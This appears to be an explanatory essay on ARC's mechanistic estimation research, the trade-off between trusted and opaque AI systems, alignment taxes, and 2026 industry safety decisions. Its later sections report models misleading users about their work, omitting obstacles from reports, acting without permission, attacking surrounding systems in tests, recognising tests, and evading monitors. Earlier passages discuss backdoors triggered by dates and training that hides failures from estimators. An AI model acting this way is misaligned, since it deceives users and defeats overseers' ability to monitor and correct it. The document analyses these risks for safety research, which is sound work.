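ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that mechanistic estimates can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. It says that every network design has a suitable estimation algorithm, and that every network of that design has an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own length. Given the network, its explanation and a tolerance ε, the algorithm must meet three conditions:

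- Its running time is at most a fixed multiple of the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error to expect from averaging 1/ε² random runs.
- It is mechanistic.

For example, if ε is 0.01, the algorithm can take about as long as 10,000 runs. A yes-or-no output that is "yes" half the time has a variance of 0.25, so the typical error must be at most half a percentage point.

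ARC asks only that estimates based on a network's structure do as well as sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. A program might ignore all but 10 bits of its input and give an arbitrary answer for each of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. An algorithm with time to check only 512 of them can't do much better than sampling.

For rare events, however, matching sampling is a very low standard. In the example with three conditions, an algorithm with time for a million runs is allowed a squared error of up to 10^-6 × 10^-18 = 10^-24. An estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10^-36, so it meets the standard. ARC expects an algorithm that never does worse than sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a great deal of structure. The case for finding rare catastrophes depends on that expectation, which goes beyond the principle.

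### One explanation for many questions

The conditions above leave a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context c, which sets the question, and a random part x. For a chatbot, c might describe a type of request and x the details. The same explanation has to work for every context, and the error condition becomes

average over c of (estimate − true average over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x

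If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 possible questions. An explanation roughly the size of the network couldn't store all the answers, so it has to describe something about how the network works. But the condition covers only the average over random questions, so the algorithm could still be badly wrong about a question an adversary chose.

An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. ARC therefore proposes a version called "train and explain", in which a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation as the network develops structure. This algorithm uses the same random choices as training and must take no more than a fixed multiple of the training time.

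If finding the explanation takes as long as training the network, the total computation doubles. ARC considers this alignment tax of 100% a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. It would also be far smaller than the tax for the sparse language models that need at least 100 times as much computing power. But nobody has an explaining algorithm for a large network, so the 100% figure is a hope rather than a measurement.

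ARC also proposes watching the training to deal with cryptographic backdoors, which may be impossible to find in the finished weights. This helps a developer that trains its own model, but not a bank that buys a finished network from a dishonest company.

The bank couldn't solve the problem by asking for an explanation along with the network. Eric Neyman says in *ARC progress update* that the estimation algorithm doesn't need to be able to check whether an explanation is true, because the explanation's accuracy comes from how the explaining algorithm produced it. An outsider would therefore have to supervise the training or trust whoever did.

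### A first test on language models

The early evidence was not encouraging. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often random text would make a small language model, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular *token* (a word or piece of a word) next. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with more than four billion runs and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost never produce the selected token.

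The most successful methods used *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that make the rare output likely and then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Suppose 1% of the inputs from this search produce the rare output, and each of those is a million times less common in the original distribution than in the search. The estimated probability is then 0.01/1,000,000, or one in 100 million.

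Another method was closer to ARC's ideas. It split the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Combining one part from any run with the other part from any other run turned 65,000 real runs into about four billion artificial ones. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. In the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper published this year at ICLR?*, someone who identified with ARC's agenda called this a negative but not conclusive result for that agenda.

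*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method can go wrong because uncorrelated quantities may still depend on each other. For example, if X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then X and X² are uncorrelated, but treating them as independent assigns a probability of 2/9 to the impossible case where X is 0 and X² is 1. In language models, this kind of mistake mainly leads to overestimates of rare events. Importance sampling, by contrast, often finds no examples of the rarest outputs, so its estimate falls to zero.

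Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that don't need an example of a failure to estimate its probability. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but 1 in 2^256 is still a good estimate of that hash's probability. Such methods could also make training safer, because a developer could adjust a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure without seeing one. Adversarial training can only correct failures that somebody has found.

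### Networks with random weights

A later result was much more promising, though it concerns untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. They wanted to estimate a given network's average output when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

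The method tracks *cumulants*, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much quantities vary individually and together. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they describe how a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, until it reaches the average output. It never runs the network on an input. When a layer multiplies numbers by weights and adds them, a simple rule gives the new cumulants. The ReLU function requires an approximation that leaves out the higher-order terms.

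A tiny network shows the steps. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and two neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)

Before the ReLU, each sum has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. After the ReLU, each neuron's output has a mean of about 0.399 and a variance of about 0.341. If a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂), then h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.682. Treating this difference as Gaussian gives an average output of 0.329, but the true average is 0.282.

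The error is large because the difference between two such neurons is far from Gaussian. A sum over hundreds of neurons is usually much closer to Gaussian, so the method works best on wide networks, which have many neurons in each layer. Tracking higher-order cumulants reduces the remaining error in wide networks, but it can make the estimate worse in narrow ones.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a related class of networks with a fixed number of layers, the time saved compared with sampling grows in proportion to the width. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide and four hidden layers deep, their best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

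These figures count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware.

The method was especially good at estimating rare events. In one test, the researchers used it to estimate how often an output neuron's value exceeded a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Its typical error was less than 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. Sampling with the same budget would almost always estimate such probabilities as zero. The method beat the others until the probabilities approached one in 57 million.

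ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts training with random weights. Keeping the estimate accurate as training changes those weights is harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that leaves them out will then be wrong. ARC hopes to use the explanation to identify which ones to track, but hasn't worked out how to do this in general.

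In 2025 Neyman reported substantial progress but no full solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. ARC has since launched a White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd to invite outsiders to improve the algorithms for random networks.

### A trained network with 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how difficult trained networks are. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

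| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Complete, with about 40 bits of surprise |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete; its estimate is about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate of the accuracy |

The network with 10 parameters divides all possible pairs of numbers into a few regions and applies a simple formula in each. ARC checked each region and found that the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. It used the size of the region where this happens to deduce an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

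ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions in the network with 432 parameters. One neuron roughly stores the largest number seen before the latest one. Another stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. ARC could understand five of the 16 neurons this way, but most of the others had too many connections.

The researchers learned enough to hand-design a larger network that does the task with 99% accuracy. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design, so they still didn't know exactly how the trained network does it.

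Ten thousand random sequences are enough to measure this network's accuracy to within about half a percentage point. ARC wants to deduce the accuracy from the weights using no more computation than sampling, and says that doing so for most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major breakthrough. Existing verifiers can handle much larger networks, but only for narrower questions.

Later in 2026, Christiano confirmed in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that the AlgZoo problem was still open. One commenter claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights. They offered to show ARC the code but did not publish it, so other readers can't check the claim.

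### Christiano's two bets

Christiano says ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always been able to explain surprising results after studying them long enough. Neural networks are an exception so far. People can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they can't predict the rate by analysing its weights. Christiano thinks neural networks differ from the phenomena already explained only in size.

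The other bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians discovered and explained their puzzles by hand, so he hopes that if automated training can find complicated behaviour, a similar automated search can explain it. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%.

Past success in mathematics gives only limited support for this bet. People choose which puzzles to study and may favor those that look solvable, whereas training selects weights only for performance. ARC allows an explanation to be as large and as hard to read as the network itself, which makes the bet more plausible than hoping people could understand everything. But researchers have not yet managed to explain a network with 432 parameters, despite substantial effort.

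Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically for trained models, handling real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Christiano runs ARC and has an interest in promoting it, but he presents its work as a gamble.

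The gamble can still be reasonable. Christiano sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. But David Matolcsi became sceptical after working at ARC for more than a year. He explains his objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which ARC recommends to its readers.

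### What an estimate could miss

Even with a working algorithm, a developer could never be sure that an explanation included all the relevant structure. For example, the three conditions for a catastrophe might share a cause that nobody had noticed. Unlike a clean record on representative tests, a low heuristic estimate doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate.

ARC's plan could make this worse because it involves training models until their estimated risk is acceptably small. A change that hides a failure from the estimation method lowers the estimated risk as much as one that removes the failure. The method would therefore have to stay accurate on networks trained to lower its estimates, not only on ordinary networks.

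The estimated probability of failure also depends on which inputs people expect. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. An estimate based on today's inputs could correctly be almost zero, yet offer no protection when 2032 arrives. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might later encounter. They would then need a very strict definition of catastrophe, so that random accidents didn't hide the deliberate behaviour they were looking for.

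ARC also considers searching for the input distribution that makes a catastrophe most likely, and training the model against it. This distribution might have to include inputs that nobody can produce. For instance, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a certain number that is too large for anyone to factor. ARC wants to remove this behaviour without knowing the factors. Ordinary adversarial training couldn't do this, because it would need an example of an input that triggers the behaviour.

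Real inputs are also difficult to model because no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. ARC would have to learn the distribution from samples. It considers this acceptable because nobody has optimised ordinary users' requests to fool the developer, whereas training may have optimised the model in a way that fools the developer. This argument is weaker for attackers' requests, because attackers choose their words to cause failures.

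Finally, the algorithm can estimate the probability of a catastrophe only if some program can recognise one. ARC suggests that a team of language models could investigate each output for signs of danger. But a model more capable than its investigators might produce a harmful output that looked safe to them, and the algorithm would then count it as safe.

ARC's proposed remedy is *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Its researchers would explain why the detector normally classifies outputs as safe, then flag any output it classified as safe for a different reason. This is meant to distinguish cases like a hospital alarm that is silent because every patient is well from one that is silent because someone has cut the wire. But nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and one ARC researcher admits that he can't begin to explain how it would work.

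Christiano suggests asking instead how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people shut down all the AI systems and investigated thoroughly. He thinks reliable answers would solve most of the problem, although they would not account for harm that the investigation failed to uncover.

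## When a weaker trusted system is worth choosing

Buyers and developers have to choose between systems long before anyone can calculate how likely a large network is to cause a catastrophe. A simple rule shows how much they need to know. Suppose a strong opaque system produces benefits worth B₁ a year and has a probability p₁ of causing a disaster in any year. A weaker trusted system produces B₂ and has a probability p₂. A disaster costs L in either case. On average, a year with each system is worth

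strong system: B₁ − p₁ × L

trusted system: B₂ − p₂ × L

The trusted system is better if its total is higher, which means that

(p₁ − p₂) × L > B₁ − B₂

In words, the probability of disaster that the weaker system avoids, times the loss, has to exceed the performance given up.

Suppose the stronger system brings a buyer benefits of 100 a year, the trusted system brings 80, and a disaster costs 10,000. Choosing the trusted system means giving up 20 a year, so it is better if it lowers the yearly probability of disaster by more than 20/10,000, or 0.2 percentage points.

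| Strong system's yearly risk | Trusted system's yearly risk | Strong system's average | Trusted system's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 50 | 70 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 80 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 90 | 80 |

In the last row, the trusted system removes all the risk and still isn't worth the benefits it gives up. If its benefits were 98 instead of 80, reducing the risk by 0.02 percentage points would be enough to justify choosing it. Where a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, as on the pneumonia records, any reduction in risk is enough.

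### When nobody knows the probability

A buyer who is unsure how likely a disaster is can average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the strong system has no serious flaw, and a 5% chance that it has one that causes a disaster in one year out of ten. Its average yearly risk of disaster is 0.5%. If the trusted system has no risk, the buyer should choose it, even though the strong system is very probably harmless.

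Experience with the strong system can change this choice. A system with the flaw would have only a 39% chance of getting through nine years without a disaster, so nine clean years would lower the chance that the flaw exists from 5% to just under 2%, and the average yearly risk to just under 0.2%. The strong system would then be the better choice. But someone has to run it for those nine years, preferably where a failure would cost much less than 10,000.

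The 5% was one expert's opinion, and another might say 0.5% or 50%. A very cautious buyer could ignore such opinions and choose the trusted system whenever the extra risk *might* exceed 0.2 percentage points. If the possible loss is large enough, this rule excludes almost every opaque system, because showing by tests alone that a yearly risk is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 years without an incident.

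A less extreme approach is to minimize the largest possible loss from choosing the wrong system. By choosing the trusted system, the buyer loses at most 20 a year. If the extra risk from the strong system could be as high as q, choosing it could lose the buyer 10,000q − 20 a year. The two losses are equal when q is 0.4 percentage points, so this buyer accepts the strong system if q is below that.

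### Losses that nobody can undo

So far the buyer has carried on after a disaster. Now suppose that a disaster would end all future benefits. A system with a yearly risk of p lasts 1/p years on average, so it produces B/p in total. The trusted system is then better if

80/p₂ > 100/p₁

This holds whenever p₂ is less than 80% of p₁, however small both risks are. With yearly risks of 0.1% and 0.07%, the strong system produces 100,000 on average and the trusted one about 114,000. The difference in risk is only 0.03 percentage points, which would not have been enough before.

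This result depends on counting distant benefits in full. If people value each year's benefits 3% less than those of the year before, the totals fall to about 3,200 for the strong system and 2,600 for the weaker one, so the strong system becomes the better choice. People can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the choice because they value the distant future differently.

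The buyer also has a reason to wait, because a disaster could be permanent, while someone who picks the trusted system can still switch to the strong one next year. Waiting gives up 20 a year in the example, and it makes sense only if people expect to learn more about the strong system's risks or make it safer in the meantime.

### Attackers and shared flaws

The yearly risk depends on whether anyone is looking for an exploit. If an exploit costs 500 to find and earns an attacker 2,000, someone will probably search for it. The risk is then close to the chance that such an exploit exists, even if ordinary use would rarely trigger it. For example, players apparently never used the cyclic attack on KataGo until researchers searched for a weakness.

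Repairs that only make exploits harder to find can still be worthwhile. If adversarial training raises the cost of searching for an exploit from 500 to 5,000, an attacker who can earn only 2,000 has no reason to try. But better AI could bring that cost back down even if the system itself doesn't change, which would weaken this protection but not a proof that rules out exploits.

When many organizations use the same system, a shared flaw can make it fail everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program, and each has a 0.2% chance of a failure each year. If the failures are independent, about two hospitals have one in a typical year, and the chance that more than ten do is less than one in 100,000. If the failures all come from one shared flaw, most years have none, but about once in 500 years the program fails at every hospital.

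The average loss is 20 a year in both cases, so the rule gives the same answer if losses add up. But a failure of all the hospitals at once is often worse than the same number of separate failures, because patients can't go to another hospital. If it caused a loss of 30,000 instead of 10,000, the trusted system would only have to lower the risk by about 0.07 percentage points.

A shared flaw also weakens the evidence from experience. If the flaw appears only after a certain date, a year of use in 1,000 hospitals may be no better a test than a year in one. An attacker who finds the flaw can also use it against all 1,000 hospitals. The hospitals could buy different programs, but programs with similar training may share weaknesses, as the Go programs did.

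### Reasons to choose the stronger system

Benefits that people never receive are losses too. If the units in the example are lives, the strong system saves 20 more people a year than the trusted one, and a disaster kills 10,000. A regulator who bans the strong system to avoid an extra yearly disaster risk of 0.1 percentage points prevents an average of ten deaths a year but fails to save 20 people. Nobody can name those 20 people, so the regulator will probably get less blame for their deaths than for a disaster. A fair comparison also has to count other disasters that a strong system might prevent, such as cyberattacks.

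A trusted system may also cause harm because people trust it too much. In the first row of the table, the trusted system lowered the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. Suppose the staff stop checking its answers, or use it for patients whom the proof doesn't cover. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the system is safe to use this way. If the risk rises to 0.35%, the remaining reduction of 0.15 percentage points no longer justifies the lost performance.

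Another difficulty is that competition can cancel the reduction in risk. If a developer releases the trusted system and all its customers move to a rival's strong one, the world gets the same benefits and risk as before, and the developer loses its income. The risk still falls if some customers stay. Caution isn't harmful in itself, but it could do harm if the developer would have spent the lost income on making the whole field safer.

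A developer may also choose the stronger system when the trusted one would be better overall, because the developer bears only part of the loss from a disaster. Suppose it receives all of the stronger system's extra benefit of 20 but would bear only 1,000 of a 10,000 loss, with the public bearing the rest. It would then choose the trusted system only if that lowered the risk of disaster by more than 2 percentage points, although any reduction above 0.2 points would make the trusted system better for everyone combined. Making the developer liable for the full loss would help, but it could not pay more than it owns.

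### What makes an alignment tax bearable

In a 2019 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, Paul Christiano used the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up by choosing a safer system. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to build the unsafe version. At the other extreme, it would be impossible to build a safe version that was useful. To get developers to choose safer systems, researchers can reduce the tax by finding safety methods that sacrifice less, and other people can make developers more willing to accept it, for instance through agreements between companies or governments.

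Some researchers use "alignment tax" more narrowly, for the drop in test scores that safety training can cause. OpenAI found such a drop in 2022 when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, and reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. This narrower definition leaves out delays, extra computing power and the uses a developer forbids, which can matter much more than a few points on a test.

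Under competition, it helps to express the tax as a delay. Suppose the computing power that a developer can afford doubles every year. A safety method that needs twice as much computing power then sets the developer back by about a year. The same conversion gives a rough idea of how some of the costs measured or hoped for so far compare:

| Method | Computing power needed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
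| OpenAI's monitoring | 1.2 times as much | 3 months |
| ARC's explanations, if they ever work | 2 times as much | 1 year |
| Sparse language models | 100 to 1,000 times as much | 7 to 10 years |

A developer with a six-month lead could add the monitoring and stay ahead, but not if it switched to sparse models. If a law slowed every developer equally, even a year's delay wouldn't change their order, though the law might not apply to developers in other countries. Customers who value trust may also pay higher prices, which would offset part of the disadvantage.

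An ongoing slowdown in research is harder for a developer to bear than a single delay. A developer that improves 20% more slowly than its rivals falls about ten weeks further behind every year, so it eventually loses any lead it had.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a solution can involve giving up some of the benefits of AI. He counts the problem as solved if people avoid a harmful AI takeover, build the dangerous kind of superintelligent agents, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and can get a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves. He says "main benefits" to allow for losses such as AI systems running 10% slower or arriving later. He also thinks giving up much more than this could easily be worth it if it made a takeover sufficiently less likely.

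Carlsmith's standard for competition is similarly modest. Safe methods only have to be competitive enough that nobody else causes a takeover by building less safe systems. How competitive they must be depends on who the rivals are and how close they are, so the same loss in performance could be acceptable one year and not the next.

He also thinks people might get many of the benefits from large numbers of fast AI agents that are only somewhat more capable than humans, which he expects to be notably safer than stronger agents. But he asks whether this approach could last, since someone might eventually build the stronger agents anyway.

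Unlike Russell, Carlsmith doesn't think people should aim for proof. He defines the problem as solved if the systems are safe, whether or not anyone knows it. This is a reasonable definition, but someone deciding whether to release a system can act only on what they know. Carlsmith accepts that this is one reason verification matters. Better evidence changes the probability that a careful developer should use in the decision rule.

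### How aviation limits learned components

Aviation regulators have insisted on strong evidence for decades. For large passenger aircraft, American and European rules require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. Tests alone can't establish this, because supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

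Regulators therefore look closely at how engineers build the software. Under DO-178C, the main standard, developers of the most critical programs must trace their code to written requirements. They must also show through tests that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

Neural networks fit these rules badly. Engineers can write a requirement for what the whole network should do, but they can't use it to explain why a particular weight is 0.37. Testing every decision in the code is easy but almost useless, because the program mainly multiplies and adds. A few inputs may exercise all its instructions and reveal very little about how it behaves on other inputs.

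This limits learned components without banning them. In 2024 the American regulator's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguished between systems that have finished learning and systems that keep learning in operation. The European regulator's guidance of the same year left out systems that learn in flight, because a system that keeps changing may no longer match the evidence engineers collected about it. Engineers can also pair a learned component with a simple monitor and a trusted backup, as on the island's electricity grid.

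The decision rule helps explain why aviation can be so strict. A crash does great harm, thousands of aircraft may share a flaw, and conventional software already flies them well, so refusing a neural network usually sacrifices little performance. Russell's comparison of AI with aviation is less helpful for chatbots, because no conventional program can do the same work.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

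In the United States, AI developers have mostly set such limits for themselves. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In effect, it promised to accept delays or weaker systems for the sake of safety, whatever its rivals did.

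Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive likewise told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

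The argument assumes that the field is safer with Anthropic near the front than without it. This may be true, but every developer can say the same about itself. If they all do, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer a general pause to a race.

A conditional promise can avoid this problem if rivals make similar promises and can check that everyone keeps them. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a different condition, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A lead makes a delay easier to bear, but this condition removes the promise when the race is closest, which is also when a developer has the strongest reason to cut corners.

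Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for outside review. These could give the public better evidence about the risks, but they don't commit the company to act on that evidence as the old promise did. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

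### Restricting GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave up some performance in September 2026, when it released its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it found two such flaws and used them in an attack.

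OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It offered the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to give defenders wider access later. It warned other customers that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that monitoring Astra whenever it used tools for customers took significant computing power.

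OpenAI wanted to protect people both from criminals who might use the model and from unauthorised actions by the model itself. Limiting access helps mainly against criminals, and OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to prevent unauthorised actions. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers told it to try, so the evidence for the monitoring was weaker than for the training.

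Other developers made similar choices. The consultancy Futurum's analysis, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserved their most cyber-capable configurations for approved users. An ordinary business therefore buys a system somewhat weaker than its supplier's best.

These limits can make defenders' work harder. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to a limited number of approved customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that the browser's maintainers had fixed them. Some security researchers complained that the limits on the programme's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage, because attackers could use freely available models without safeguards. If they are right, defenders will find some flaws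 too late, which offsets part of the safety gained by limiting access.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* explains that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and could handle more complex jobs alone. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even when this could be risky.

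OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI wants a model that stays within its limits but doesn't give up when a task gets hard. Training a model to persist can make it more likely to ignore a limit in its way. Still, GPT-6 Astra was both more capable and better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol.

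Scrapping the earlier version delayed OpenAI only briefly. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The article also reports that OpenAI had recently resumed training its most capable systems, which it had paused after a separate incident, and had cut off their internet access.

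Delaying the use of a stronger system loses much less benefit than choosing a weaker system for good. In the earlier example, two months without the stronger system would mean about 3.3 in lost benefits. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the total probability of a disaster by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

It is less clear how much safer the new model was. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of misleading reports. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some of them, so Mowshowitz argues that similar scores could hide worse behaviour. These comparisons are with GPT-6, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on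 GPT-6.1.

Withholding a strong system is different from choosing a verifiable one. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, its customers kept using GPT-6 Astra, which is also opaque. Both p₁ and p₂ in the decision rule were unknown, so OpenAI had to estimate the difference between them with tests that the models might detect as tests. For a verifiable system, such as the island's grid controller, the evidence would include a proof.

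A developer can also withhold a model from the public but keep using it internally. The Hugging Face attack showed that cancelling a launch protects outsiders only if the developer also contains the model in its own laboratory.
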